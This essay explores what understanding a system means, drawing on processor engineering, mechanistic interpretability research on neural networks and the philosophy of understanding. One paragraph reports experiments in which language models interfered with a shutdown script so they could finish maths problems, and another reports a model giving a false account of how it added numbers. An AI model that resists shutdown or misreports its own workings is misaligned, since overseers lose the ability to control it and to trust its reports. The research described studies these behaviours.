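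Networks can have such mixed units because they can represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts. If each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others, the three patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Later units can measure how far the current pattern points in each direction and replace negative results with zero. When only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The signal is weaker, but the nonzero readings still identify the concepts present. The arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but it makes individual units harder to interpret, since the second unit responds positively to the second concept and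 negatively to the third.

Olah considers variables, which interpretability researchers call features, more important than modules. A program written as one enormous function would be hard to understand, but Olah thinks one whose memory had no consistent meanings would be far harder. In his view, modules make a system easier to explain once understandable features have made an explanation possible. Parnas could concentrate on modules because the programmers already knew what their variables meant.

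The comparison could still fail, because the compiled program once had source code with variables in it, and nobody knows whether a network has an equivalent. According to Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the field's core hypothesis is that networks learn algorithms people can understand, even though training does not reward legibility.

### Does anyone know what they are asking for?

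Some researchers think people already understand neural networks. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people know the structure of these networks because they designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function each one should approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases even though nobody can predict everything they will do. Guest and colleagues conclude that "understanding" isn't a technical term in this debate, and that the talk of mystery helps to sell AI. Chirimuuta makes the milder claim that networks aren't literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their internal workings.

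These points are correct, but a person can know a system's purpose and all its basic parts without knowing its method. For example, someone could know that a circuit adds numbers and is made of NAND gates without knowing whether it passes carries along a chain or works them out ahead of time. The method determines the circuit's speed and how it can fail. Designers choose an adder's method, or a synthesis program selects one that people invented, but nobody chooses a neural network's method. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise accepts that a single unit does nothing mysterious, but argues that it is no longer practically possible to predict which abilities will appear as networks grow. Guest and colleagues could correctly answer that unpredictable systems can still be well understood. The lack of a known method is therefore a better reason than surprising abilities to say that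 people don't understand networks.

In *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), Hill asks what an explanation of deep learning would look like, and sees no reason why a network should divide the world as people do. People expect a network that recognises dogs to have parts for wet noses, ears and fur, but they may not know how they recognise dogs themselves, and might be using the dog's gait or the tilt of its head. Hill calls deep learning a "white box" whose workings don't fit familiar concepts.

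Olah partly shares this worry, and considers defining a feature as any of the independent units into which a network's activations divide, whether or not people have a word for it. Olah says this definition is vague. It would let researchers discover features that nobody expected, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone could make sense of them.

### A network that adds

In 2023, Nanda and several colleagues published an explanation of an unfamiliar method that a small network had learned. They had trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network learned to do this from examples, without being given a rule.

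It doesn't use columns and carries. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding the numbers becomes a rotation and going past 112 means starting another turn. If k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows, the number a becomes the angle θ<sub>a</sub> = 2πka/113. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles for a and b with rules from school trigonometry:

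cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub>) = cos θ<sub>a</sub> cos θ<sub>b</sub> − sin θ<sub>a</sub> sin θ<sub>b</sub>

sin(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub>) = sin θ<sub>a</sub> cos θ<sub>b</sub> + cos θ<sub>a</sub> sin θ<sub>b</sub>

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + θ<sub>b</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>). The score is 1 when c is the right remainder and lower for every other c. With k = 1, the wrong answers next to the right one would score 0.998, which is close enough to 1 to risk a mistake. The network therefore does the calculation with five values of k and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well for one value of k scores badly for others.

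Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that handle the two inputs consisted mostly of waves with a few frequencies. The formula for the scores accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. The network did much worse when the researchers removed the five frequencies from the calculation, but not when they removed the rest. These tests are much stronger than most of those in the 6502 experiment, because the researchers had a precise hypothesis and could predict what each intervention should do.

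This comes close to what an engineer can say about an adder, and it partly answers Hill. Nobody would have looked for a part that computes the cosine of a number, but people could understand it once they had found it. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described the core of the field as taking a single finished network and understanding it, even if this takes a long time. For the adding network, the explanation of the finished network then led to an account of what had happened during training.

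However, the network is tiny, with only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Later in 2023, other researchers found that networks with slightly different designs can learn a different method for the same sums. An explanation of one network therefore may not hold for another that does the same task, much as Models 30 and 70 of the System/360 put the same sum in the same register in different ways.

### Inside a language model

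Researchers have only fragments of such explanations for language models. To separate the mixed concepts, they train a simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations using a few features at a time. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. One was for music genres that express discontent. That is too many features for people to read, so Anthropic uses AI to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. A list of concepts also doesn't explain how the model uses them, just as a list of a program's variables doesn't explain what the program does.

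In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published examples of circuits (groups of features that work together) in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which, together with a feature for capitals, led to the answer "Austin".

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity recorded for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With activity recorded for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". If the Texas features had been active without affecting the answer, replacing them should have made no difference. Nanda considers such experiments a major advantage over neuroscience. In activation patching, a researcher can run a model on a question about Michael Jordan's sport and copy part of the activity into a run about Babe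 Ruth. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part helped to supply the fact.

The same project examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1, rather than the one the researchers had found inside it.

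Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed hours to follow the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The share of everything the model does that they could explain would be far smaller, because they chose which prompts to try, and people use these models for conversations and tasks that run to thousands of words.

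Later work hasn't closed the gap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026) argues that better tools have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation larger and harder to notice. Someone who finds a feature for Texas may feel they understand how the model answers questions about Texas, even though other parts of the model might not use that feature. Similarly, the 6502's "brightness" transistors had nothing to do with setting a pixel's brightness.

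### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

Anthropic's circuits also may not show how the original model works, because the researchers found them by replacing parts of the model with substitutes that are easier to read. They trained each substitute to give the same outputs as the part it replaced, with only a few features active at once, but it may compute those outputs differently. Similarly, the timing experiments on Intel's chips couldn't distinguish between arrangements of gates that took the same time.

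Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a network that removes minus signs. It takes a list of numbers and gives the absolute value of each, so −0.3 becomes 0.3. If ReLU(x) means x with negative values replaced by zero, the network computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

separately for each number on the list. When Olah trained a substitute on random lists, it learned the same two features per number. Then he made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The substitute developed a feature that responded to this list as a whole and produced all three 1s at once.

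Training had favoured this feature because the substitute could handle a common list with one active feature instead of three. The substitute's outputs were still accurate on the training data, but a researcher who studied it would wrongly conclude that the original network had memorised the list.

In the original mechanism, a slight change to the first number affects only the first output, but in the substitute it can affect the first three outputs together. When Olah added a penalty for such differences during training, the false feature disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and notes that, because of superposition, an exact match may be the wrong goal for real models. The problem matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where a substitute that has always agreed with the original may stop doing so. Those are also the inputs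 for which Filan's developers would most need a trustworthy explanation.

Researchers can also misread the result of an intervention on the real network. Nanda gives the example of a study from David Bau's group that edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the researchers seemed to have found the stored fact and replaced it. But later work suggested that the edit had left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. When a question about Barack Obama's birthplace followed a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model could answer "Rome". An engineer who corrects one entry in a processor's division table doesn't expect that entry to appear as the result of other calculations.

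### Complete or useful?

By July 2025 Nanda no longer expected researchers to understand language models completely. He told Wiblin that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of their complexity to guarantee that they were safe. Wiblin's summary is that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda still thought that a method that detected deception with medium reliability would be extremely helpful as one of several safeguards. His team had already changed its work to reflect this view. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure their progress. In his talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited research at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

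Others are more hopeful. Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. This is closer to Nanda's view than it sounds, because a doctor can diagnose a disease without knowing everything about the body. The Alignment Research Center is aiming higher. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation will look for mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and use them to detect and correct dangerous behaviour, and calls this an ambitious bet. Nanda's change of mind is significant evidence because he had worked for years towards the more ambitious goal, but he was judging what people can do in the time available, so it doesn't show that a complete explanation is impossible.

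A partial understanding of a model can be enough to explain a worrying behaviour, as Nanda's own team showed without tracing any circuits. In some tests, language models had interfered with a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers first read the reasoning that the model wrote out before it acted, and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. That reasoning could have been misleading, as it was in the comparisons of atomic numbers, so they tested it by changing the instructions. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it stopped interfering, even when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model.

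## What a person must be able to do to understand a system

Nanda's team could explain why a model interfered with its own shutdown, and could stop it from doing so, without knowing what most of the model's weights do. Perhaps they understood the behaviour but not the model. Or perhaps understanding a system just means being able to explain and change what it does. Philosophers have defended several views of what understanding is, and who counts as understanding a processor depends on the view. A processor that gets a sum wrong is a simple case for comparing these views.

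### A wrong sum

Suppose a program on a company's server adds 1 to 4,294,967,295 and gets 0. The right answer is 4,294,967,296, or 2<sup>32</sup>. In binary, 4,294,967,295 is 32 ones in a row, so adding 1 starts a carry in the first column that travels through all 32.

The server's processor has a 64-bit adder that saves time by working in halves. While it adds the lower 32 bits, it computes the upper 32 twice, once for a carry of 0 and once for a carry of 1. The carry out of the lower half then selects one of the two results. In one core of this chip, the gates along the carry's path all happen to be slightly slow. When the core lowers its voltage to save power, the carry arrives just after the clock tick ends. By then the adder has already output the upper half computed for a carry of 0, so every bit of the answer is 0.

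A programming mistake could produce the same 0 on a perfectly good chip, if the program keeps only the lowest 32 bits of each result. So could a design error, such as a missing connection between the two halves, which would affect every chip of this model. A few trials tell the three causes apart:

| Trial | Late carry in one core | Program keeps only 32 bits | Design lacks the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
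| Repeat the sum on another chip of the same model | 4,294,967,296 | 0 | 0 |
| Make sure the program keeps all 64 bits | 0 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |
| Add 4,294,967,295 to itself | 8,589,934,590 | 4,294,967,294 | 4,294,967,294 |

In the last trial the slow core gets the right answer. The top column of the lower half now contains two 1s, so it produces a carry without waiting for the columns to its right.

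### Knowing the cause without grasping it

Suppose an engineer correctly tells the programmer that the carry was late. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) gives a similar example, in which all the gauges in a 1991 Volkswagen have gone dead and a mechanic tells the driver that the ignition switch is bad. The driver has an excellent reason to believe this but doesn't see how a bad switch could stop a speedometer. Accepting more facts on the mechanic's word might not help, just as a student can accept every line of a proof from a teacher without seeing why the theorem holds.

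Grimm suggests that the driver lacks the ability to say what would happen if things were different, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. A logic designer who hears "the carry was late" can work out that adding 4,294,967,295 to itself will succeed, but a programmer who knows only the phrase can't. Grimm is also sympathetic to the reply that the driver does understand something, namely that the gauges would have worked with a good switch. If that reply is right, the programmer and the designer differ only in how much they understand.

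Jonathan Kvanvig, another philosopher who treats understanding as a kind of grasp, focuses on connections inside a person's mind: "the grasping of relations between items of information," in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Kvanvig thinks the information must be true but may be acquired by luck. If a reader happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches from a shelf of bad ones, he thinks the reader can understand the subject, even though the reader's beliefs don't count as knowledge because they could so easily have been false.

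Grimm disagrees, and imagines a visitor watching a blacksmith bring a hammer down on chestnuts. The anvil is normally so hot that each nut bursts by itself at the moment the hammer touches it. One day the anvil is cold, and the hammer does break the nut. The visitor says that the hammer broke it, which is true, but would have said the same on any other day. Grimm concludes that the visitor doesn't understand why the nut broke. Similarly, an engineer who blames a late carry for every wrong sum will sometimes be right without understanding the error, and will send a good chip back to the factory when the program is at fault.

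### Ability or knowledge?

If understanding requires answering what-if questions, it may simply be an ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills describes it as "cognitive control". A person who understands why something is so, rather than merely accepting the reason, can draw new conclusions from the connection between the reason and the result. Other philosophers add that the ability must carry over to new cases. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one they have never seen.

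In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict what a system will do, rather than with knowledge. The theory has to be intelligible to the person using it. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a test for this. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". A logic designer passes this test by seeing that the sums with the longest carries will fail first, before calculating any delays.

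De Regt doesn't require the theory to be true, so scientists can gain understanding from simplified models. He still requires explanations to be consistent and to fit observations, though he treats these as values that scientists may weigh differently from case to case. The reviewer objects that a story made up to suit the facts could meet these requirements without giving anyone understanding.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, raises a version of this worry about Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that understanding something means having a mental picture of it that one can adjust to draw useful conclusions. Suppose somebody invents a detailed history in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. The inventor can fluently correct small slips in the story and extend it to new questions. Yet the story doesn't improve anyone's understanding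 of elephants, and Kelp thinks it wouldn't even if it turned out, by coincidence, to be true.

Kelp also argues that a person can understand without having the abilities. He imagines a being that can't infer or predict anything but already knows everything, including the result of every inference, and he thinks it would understand everything. Few people have firm intuitions about such a being, but he also takes a more ordinary example from Wilkenfeld. A dyslexic student may understand a subject and still be unable to do the tasks that teachers use to test it. Doing those tasks is then evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself, and Kelp concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

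For Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, the important knowledge is of explanations. He calls all the correct explanations of a fact, together with the relations between them, its "explanatory nexus". Other things being equal, whoever grasps more of the nexus understands the fact better. For the wrong sum it includes this chain:

low voltage → slower gates → late carry → wrong upper half

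The causes of the fault also include the small differences in manufacturing that made these gates slow to begin with. Two engineers could both list low voltage, slow gates and a late carry as causes. But only an engineer who knows that low voltage causes the fault by slowing the gates can see that a slower clock would also cure it, without any change in voltage.

Kelp thinks that understanding takes more than explanations. He borrows an example from Peter Lipton, in which Galileo supposes that heavy things fall faster than light ones and asks what would happen if someone tied a heavy weight to a light one. The light weight should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is heavier than either weight, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that the rate of fall can't depend on weight, without explaining what it does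 depend on. Lipton and Kelp think people understand more after hearing the argument. The trial on a second chip similarly rules out a programming mistake without being part of the explanation of the wrong sum. Khalifa has replied, in a passage that Kelp quotes, that anyone who knows the correct explanation should already be able to rule out its rivals, since otherwise they have only guessed. Kelp answers that people can know an explanation because a reliable person told them, and still be unable to tell which is right when someone equally reliable offers a different one.

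The dispute matters less for processors than it seems to. When something goes wrong, an engineer spends much of their time ruling out rival explanations, and both philosophers think this matters for understanding. They disagree about whether it is part of understanding or a condition for having any.

### Understanding the sum and understanding the processor

Understanding a single fact, such as why the answer was 0, differs from understanding a whole object, such as the processor. Philosophers call the second kind objectual understanding. An engineer can have either kind without much of the other. A technician who has seen twenty late carries may explain this one perfectly and know little else about the chip. The chip's retired chief architect may have no idea why this sum was wrong, despite knowing the chip better than anybody.

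Khalifa thinks that understanding why things are so covers everything philosophically important about understanding a subject, so the second notion is only a convenience. On this view, understanding a processor means understanding why it does the many things it does. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other. Separate explanations do seem to leave something out, because someone could know why each of a thousand instructions gives the result it does and never notice that half of them use the same adder.

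To understand something well, a person must connect the facts they know about it. In Kelp's example, someone learns four facts about a strip of litmus paper: a drop of some liquid turned it red, only acids do this, the liquid was an acid, and this is why the paper turned red. They hear each fact from a different person in a different language. They speak all four languages but haven't yet put the facts together, so they understand very little. Kelp therefore defines the greatest possible understanding of something as knowledge that is both complete and "maximally well-connected", meaning that the person's beliefs support one another in the way the facts do. The closer a person comes to this ideal, the more they understand.

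A person can know everything in a set of design files, as with the four unconnected facts, without knowing how the pieces connect. An engineer who had memorised every line of a processor's code, one module at a time, would score highly for completeness but might still not see that a delay in the adder could corrupt an address and make a program read the wrong part of memory.

Kelp gives no formula for the distance from the ideal, and admits that nobody has a detailed account of degrees of understanding. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, instead judges understanding by how well a person grasps a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well the person can justify it. A person can be strong on one of these and weak on another, so there may be no single scale on which to place everybody, including the people who make and use a processor.

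### Four people and four tests

Suppose the company asks four people about the core with the late carry: the chip's architect, the logic designer who wrote the adder, a process engineer from the factory and the programmer who found the fault. Each has to predict which other sums will go wrong, explain the 0, get correct totals from the server today and make the next chip less prone to the fault. Real people know more than their job titles suggest, but their answers might look like this:

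| | Predict | Explain | Repair | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Knows which instructions use the adder, but not which numbers upset it | In outline | Suggests a higher minimum voltage | Can allow two ticks for an addition and estimate the cost in speed |
| Logic designer | Can list the sums with long carries | Knows why the answer is 0 and not some other number | Can't rewire a finished chip | Can shorten the carry's path |
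| Process engineer | Expects more failures as the chip ages, but can't say in which sums | Knows why this core fails when others don't | Can't rework a finished chip | Can make the gates more uniform |
| Programmer | Knows only the sums already tried | Can't | Moves the program to another core | Can't |

The logic designer does best at prediction and the programmer worst. The order is nearly reversed for repair, because the programmer can get the server working in five minutes. The architect probably does best at redesign, since only the architect can judge whether a fix would slow the chip down too much to be worthwhile. In the explanation test, the logic designer and the process engineer explain different aspects of the same event. Only the logic designer can explain why the result was 0 rather than 17, and only the process engineer can explain why it happened in this core rather than its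 neighbour.

One could try to save a single ranking by dropping some of the tests, most obviously repair. The programmer needed to know only where the fault occurs to cure it, and Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt-out part in a radio they didn't understand. Kelp's account gives a principled reason to discount the logic designer's failure too. On his view, a person understands something if they know enough about it to do the task at hand, given whatever other skills the task requires. The designer knows exactly which wire is slow and lacks only a way to reach inside a finished chip, which isn't a gap in understanding.

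With repair set aside, the programmer ranks last on every remaining ability, which seems right, but the other three still can't be put in a single order. Khalifa expects this. When one person grasps everything another does and more, comparing them is easy, as with a leading atmospheric physicist and a first-year student who both understand why the sky is blue. When each grasps something the other misses, he says, there may be no clear way to decide who understands better unless the context determines which differences matter.

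### Useful falsehoods

All four people also treat the chip's voltages as 0s and 1s, which is not quite accurate. If a person had to hold only true beliefs about a chip to understand it, this would count against everyone in the industry.

Catherine Elgin argues that such simplifications can give real understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a paint shop's sample card for a colour called jonquil yellow. The patch on the card may differ slightly from the paint, but it still shows a customer what the paint looks like. Elgin thinks scientific models such as the ideal gas law, which leaves out the forces between distant molecules, work the same way. They are false as descriptions, but they display a feature that the real thing shares. A truth table displays what an adder does in much the same sense.

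Michael Strevens gives a different reason for tolerating the gas law's falsehood. The law can leave out long-range forces because they make no real difference to the behaviour it explains, and their omission shows the reader that they don't matter. This reason is more helpful for engineers because they can also use it to tell when a simplification will fail. The exact time a carry arrives doesn't affect the sum in a healthy adder, provided it arrives before the tick ends, but it does in the slow core. Someone who thinks only in 0s and 1s understands why healthy adders give the right answer but can't explain why the slow core's adder doesn't.

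### Levels and stances

In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that anyone studying a machine that processes information should ask about it at three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise them, and they fit the adder easily:

| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the adder |
|---|---|---|
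| Computational | What is the goal, and why is it the right one? | To add two numbers, because the program needs a total |
| Algorithmic | How does the machine represent things, and what steps does it follow? | Binary digits, with carries, in two halves |
| Implementation | What physical thing carries out the steps? | Gates made of transistors |

Marr's levels differ from the layers of a chip because they are kinds of question, and one can ask all three about any layer. A transistor, for example, has a goal, a method and a physical make-up. The levels are fairly independent. An abacus and a processor can have the same goal, and two adders with the same goal can use different methods.

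Complete knowledge of a system at one level doesn't provide knowledge of the other levels, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe of trained neural networks. Explaining the wrong sum requires knowing both the algorithm, which makes the upper half wait for the longest carry, and the implementation, which made that wait too long.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached understanding through prediction and described three stances a person can take toward a system. A person taking the *physical stance* predicts what it will do from its material and the laws of physics. A person taking the *design stance* assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. A person taking the *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and goals and expects it to act sensibly on them. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. A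 human opponent can't calculate its next move from its transistors, or even from its program, but can often guess the move by assuming that the machine wants to win.

The design stance lets the programmer correctly predict the results of billions of additions while knowing nothing about gates. But Dennett pointed out that it is reliable only while the machine works as designed. When the programmer predicted 4,294,967,296 and the core returned 0, thinking more about what adders are for would not have revealed the reason. Somebody had to take the physical stance towards one small part of the chip. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence of understanding if they all concern a machine that is working properly.

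### Opaque to whom?

The programmer might describe the adder as a black box. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, gave a more exact account of what this could mean. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing about it. The late carry can therefore be opaque to the programmer but not to the logic designer, and it can stop being opaque to the programmer if the designer explains the fault and the programmer understands the explanation.

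Humphreys added a stronger notion for cases in which a person, because of human limits, could never know all the relevant elements. Long computations are the natural example, because each step is easy to understand but there are too many steps for a person to follow. A core can do a billion additions in less than a second, and a person who checked one every second would need almost 32 years.

Humphreys's definition doesn't say which elements are relevant, so a person has to settle that by deciding what they want to know. If every step of the computation is relevant, no one has ever had a clear view of what a computer did in the last second. But someone who only wants to know whether the design adds correctly can rely on a short proof and ignore nearly all the steps.

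### Does anyone understand a bicycle?

The same issue comes up with the word "fully". A familiar argument runs as follows:

1. To understand a system fully, a person must know every detail on which its behaviour depends.
2. A bicycle's behaviour depends on how the atoms in its frame hold together and how its rubber grips the road, and nobody knows all of those details.
3. So nobody fully understands a bicycle.
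4. But a good bicycle mechanic does fully understand bicycles, as people ordinarily use the words.
5. So "fully" can't mean "in every detail". It must mean something like "well enough to answer every question in a certain range".

The fourth step is open to doubt. Kelp and Khalifa both describe an ideal that no human being will reach. Khalifa defines ideal understanding as understanding that is logically impossible to improve, and remarks that "we might as well aim high". Somebody who uses "fully" this way can accept without embarrassment that nobody fully understands a bicycle. The argument therefore doesn't prove that "fully" *must* be relative to a range of questions.

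The absolute sense of understanding is useless for most purposes, because by that standard people don't understand bicycles or processors. People who ask whether modern processors are beyond human understanding presumably think processors differ from bicycles in this respect, and we could only tell whether they do by using a more modest standard.

A similar argument arises about single facts. The philosopher Bradford Skow holds that to understand why litmus paper turned red, a person must know both that acid turned it red and how acid has this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others reply that this requirement would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook can understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions without knowing the chemistry. The reply is convincing for the cook, but a chemist who wanted to breed an onion that didn't sting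 would need to know more.

A bicycle and a processor do differ if understanding a system means being able to answer a range of questions about it. A mechanic can say why a chain slips, how to straighten a wheel and what a different gear would do. With 48 teeth at the pedals and 16 at the back wheel, for instance, the wheel turns three times for each turn of the pedals, and with 24 at the back it turns twice. One person can learn to answer practically every question of this kind about a bicycle. The matching questions about a processor are in the table of four people and four tests, and none of the four people could answer them all.

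Whether a person understands even a bicycle depends on the range of tasks they must be able to do. A moving bicycle can stay upright without a rider, and books used to credit this to the spinning of the wheels or to the front wheel trailing behind its steering axis. In 2011 a group of engineers built a bicycle that steadied itself with neither effect. Someone designing a riderless bicycle has to take this result into account, though a mechanic can ignore it.

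### Is this too cheap?

If people can pick the range of questions, it seems that anybody can fully understand anything. For example, the programmer fully understands the processor with respect to what an add instruction should return. Kelp's account is open to this objection because he lets the context set the task and allows it to be very easy. When people are talking about small children, getting a few simple multiple-choice questions right may be enough.

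Khalifa sets a minimum that a person must meet in every context, however relaxed, to count as understanding something. This rules out people with no grasp at all, but the minimum is low. Khalifa says his own understanding of why his car moves consists of little more than being able to press the pedal. He counts this as understanding on the roads of Vermont, but not in a repair shop.

A better reply is that the person who claims to understand doesn't get to choose the range. Kelp repeats an example of Wilkenfeld's in which primary school teachers say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland. A committee hiring a professor of geography would have to deny that the same pupil understands it. The committee's purpose sets the standard, and the pupil can't lower it by preferring easier questions. Similarly, a company that runs a bank's accounts on a server can't claim to understand the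 machine just because it knows what sums the machine should give. This reply works less well when people have different purposes. A chip maker and its customer may each have a reasonable range in mind, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

People who claim to understand a system can at least state the range of questions they can answer. Anyone can check "I can predict which sums this core will get wrong" in an afternoon, whereas "I fully understand this chip" is hard to assess. If someone picks an easy range, everybody can see how small the claim is. Some comparisons also hold for any range. The logic designer can answer every question about the adder that a student with a truth table can, and many others, so no choice of questions would put the student ahead.

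What-if questions make cheating harder still, because each has many close variants. Somebody could memorise that 4,294,967,295 + 1 fails on this core and that 4,294,967,295 + 4,294,967,295 doesn't, but still be unable to answer a question about 4,294,967,294 + 2. A person who understood the fault would say that the carry now starts one column further along, so it has slightly less far to travel and may just arrive in time. A fair range of questions has to include such variants, and it is hard to prepare for them all without understanding the adder. Even a modest range is hard to answer. Many people who believe they know how the pedals drive a bicycle forward are badly wrong, which is an example of Keil's illusion of explanatory depth.

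These replies deal with people who choose questions that flatter them, but they don't help when nobody knows which questions to ask. Before Spectre was discovered, a good processor engineer could have passed a demanding examination on speculative execution without knowing that it could leak data, because the examiner probably wouldn't have thought to ask about that.

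## Whether a team can understand what no member does

The company could question its four people together, as a panel, about the late carry. The panel would pass all four tests, though none of its members could alone. This is roughly what people have in mind when they think a company understands its processor even if no employee does, as Filan thought of laptops and their makers. It is less clear whether a panel that passes understands the processor or only manages without understanding it.

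### Ninety-nine authors

The same difficulty arises for knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which last for a tiny fraction of a second. The paper had 99 authors, and one of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how they did the work. They spent about 50 person-years making the equipment and improving the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data, so if the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

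Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A few people wrote the draft, but the others corrected it and met to argue about the analysis. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. One person would have needed 280 years to do all the work, which would have been pointless because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better method within three years.

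Hardwig thinks a person can reasonably believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even without being able to follow those reasons. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. But he denies that such trust is evidence for the belief itself. Someone has to have the evidence, and he asks who knows the result when several people have a piece each. His example uses letters for the facts, but a late carry fits it well:

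1. A knows that each gate takes 11 picoseconds at the lowest voltage.
2. B knows that the clock allows 210 picoseconds for the carry.
3. C knows that A is right about the gates, and that the carry passes through 20 of them, so it takes 220 picoseconds.
4. D knows that B and C are right about their figures, and that a carry slower than the clock allows gives a wrong sum. D concludes that the core will sometimes add wrongly.
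5. E knows that D is right.

A, B and C haven't drawn the conclusion. D has drawn it but never measured a gate or a clock, and E has only D's word. Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. The first is that D and E know the core will add wrongly, which would mean people can know things without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding them. The second is that the five know it as a community, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". A philosopher could also deny that anybody knows it, but would then have to say the same of much of science. Hardwig suggests the second description may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence.

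The first description doesn't work for understanding. Grimm's driver could learn from a mechanic that the ignition switch was bad and still not see how it had stopped the speedometer. Trusting B and C may give D knowledge, but trust alone doesn't give D any understanding of the fault. So either the five understand the fault together or nobody does yet. This fault is simple enough that D could come to understand it individually by having the others explain their figures for half an hour. Nobody could do that for the whole physics experiment or a whole processor.

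### Three views of group understanding

In *Group Understanding*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd classifies the possible positions. The simplest is that a group understands something if all or most of its members do. This view doesn't require a group mind, and it suits statements such as "the public understands how vaccines work", which a survey could settle. It also implies that a chip company doesn't understand its processor, because most of its employees don't.

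Adding up members can give strange results even when each of them understands something. In one of Boyd's examples, two historians disagree about why Rome fell. One blames invasions and the other corruption, and in the story either would have been enough. Each historian partly understands the fall of Rome, but as a pair they can't give anyone a consistent explanation. Another problem, which Boyd adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is how to count. Suppose a chip crashed because its voltage was low and it was hot, and three engineers hold these opinions:

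| | The voltage was too low | The chip was too hot | The two together caused the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Second engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Third engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group seems to have the full explanation if its members vote on each cause, but not if they vote on the explanation itself. A defender of this view can choose one way of counting, but needs a reason to prefer it.

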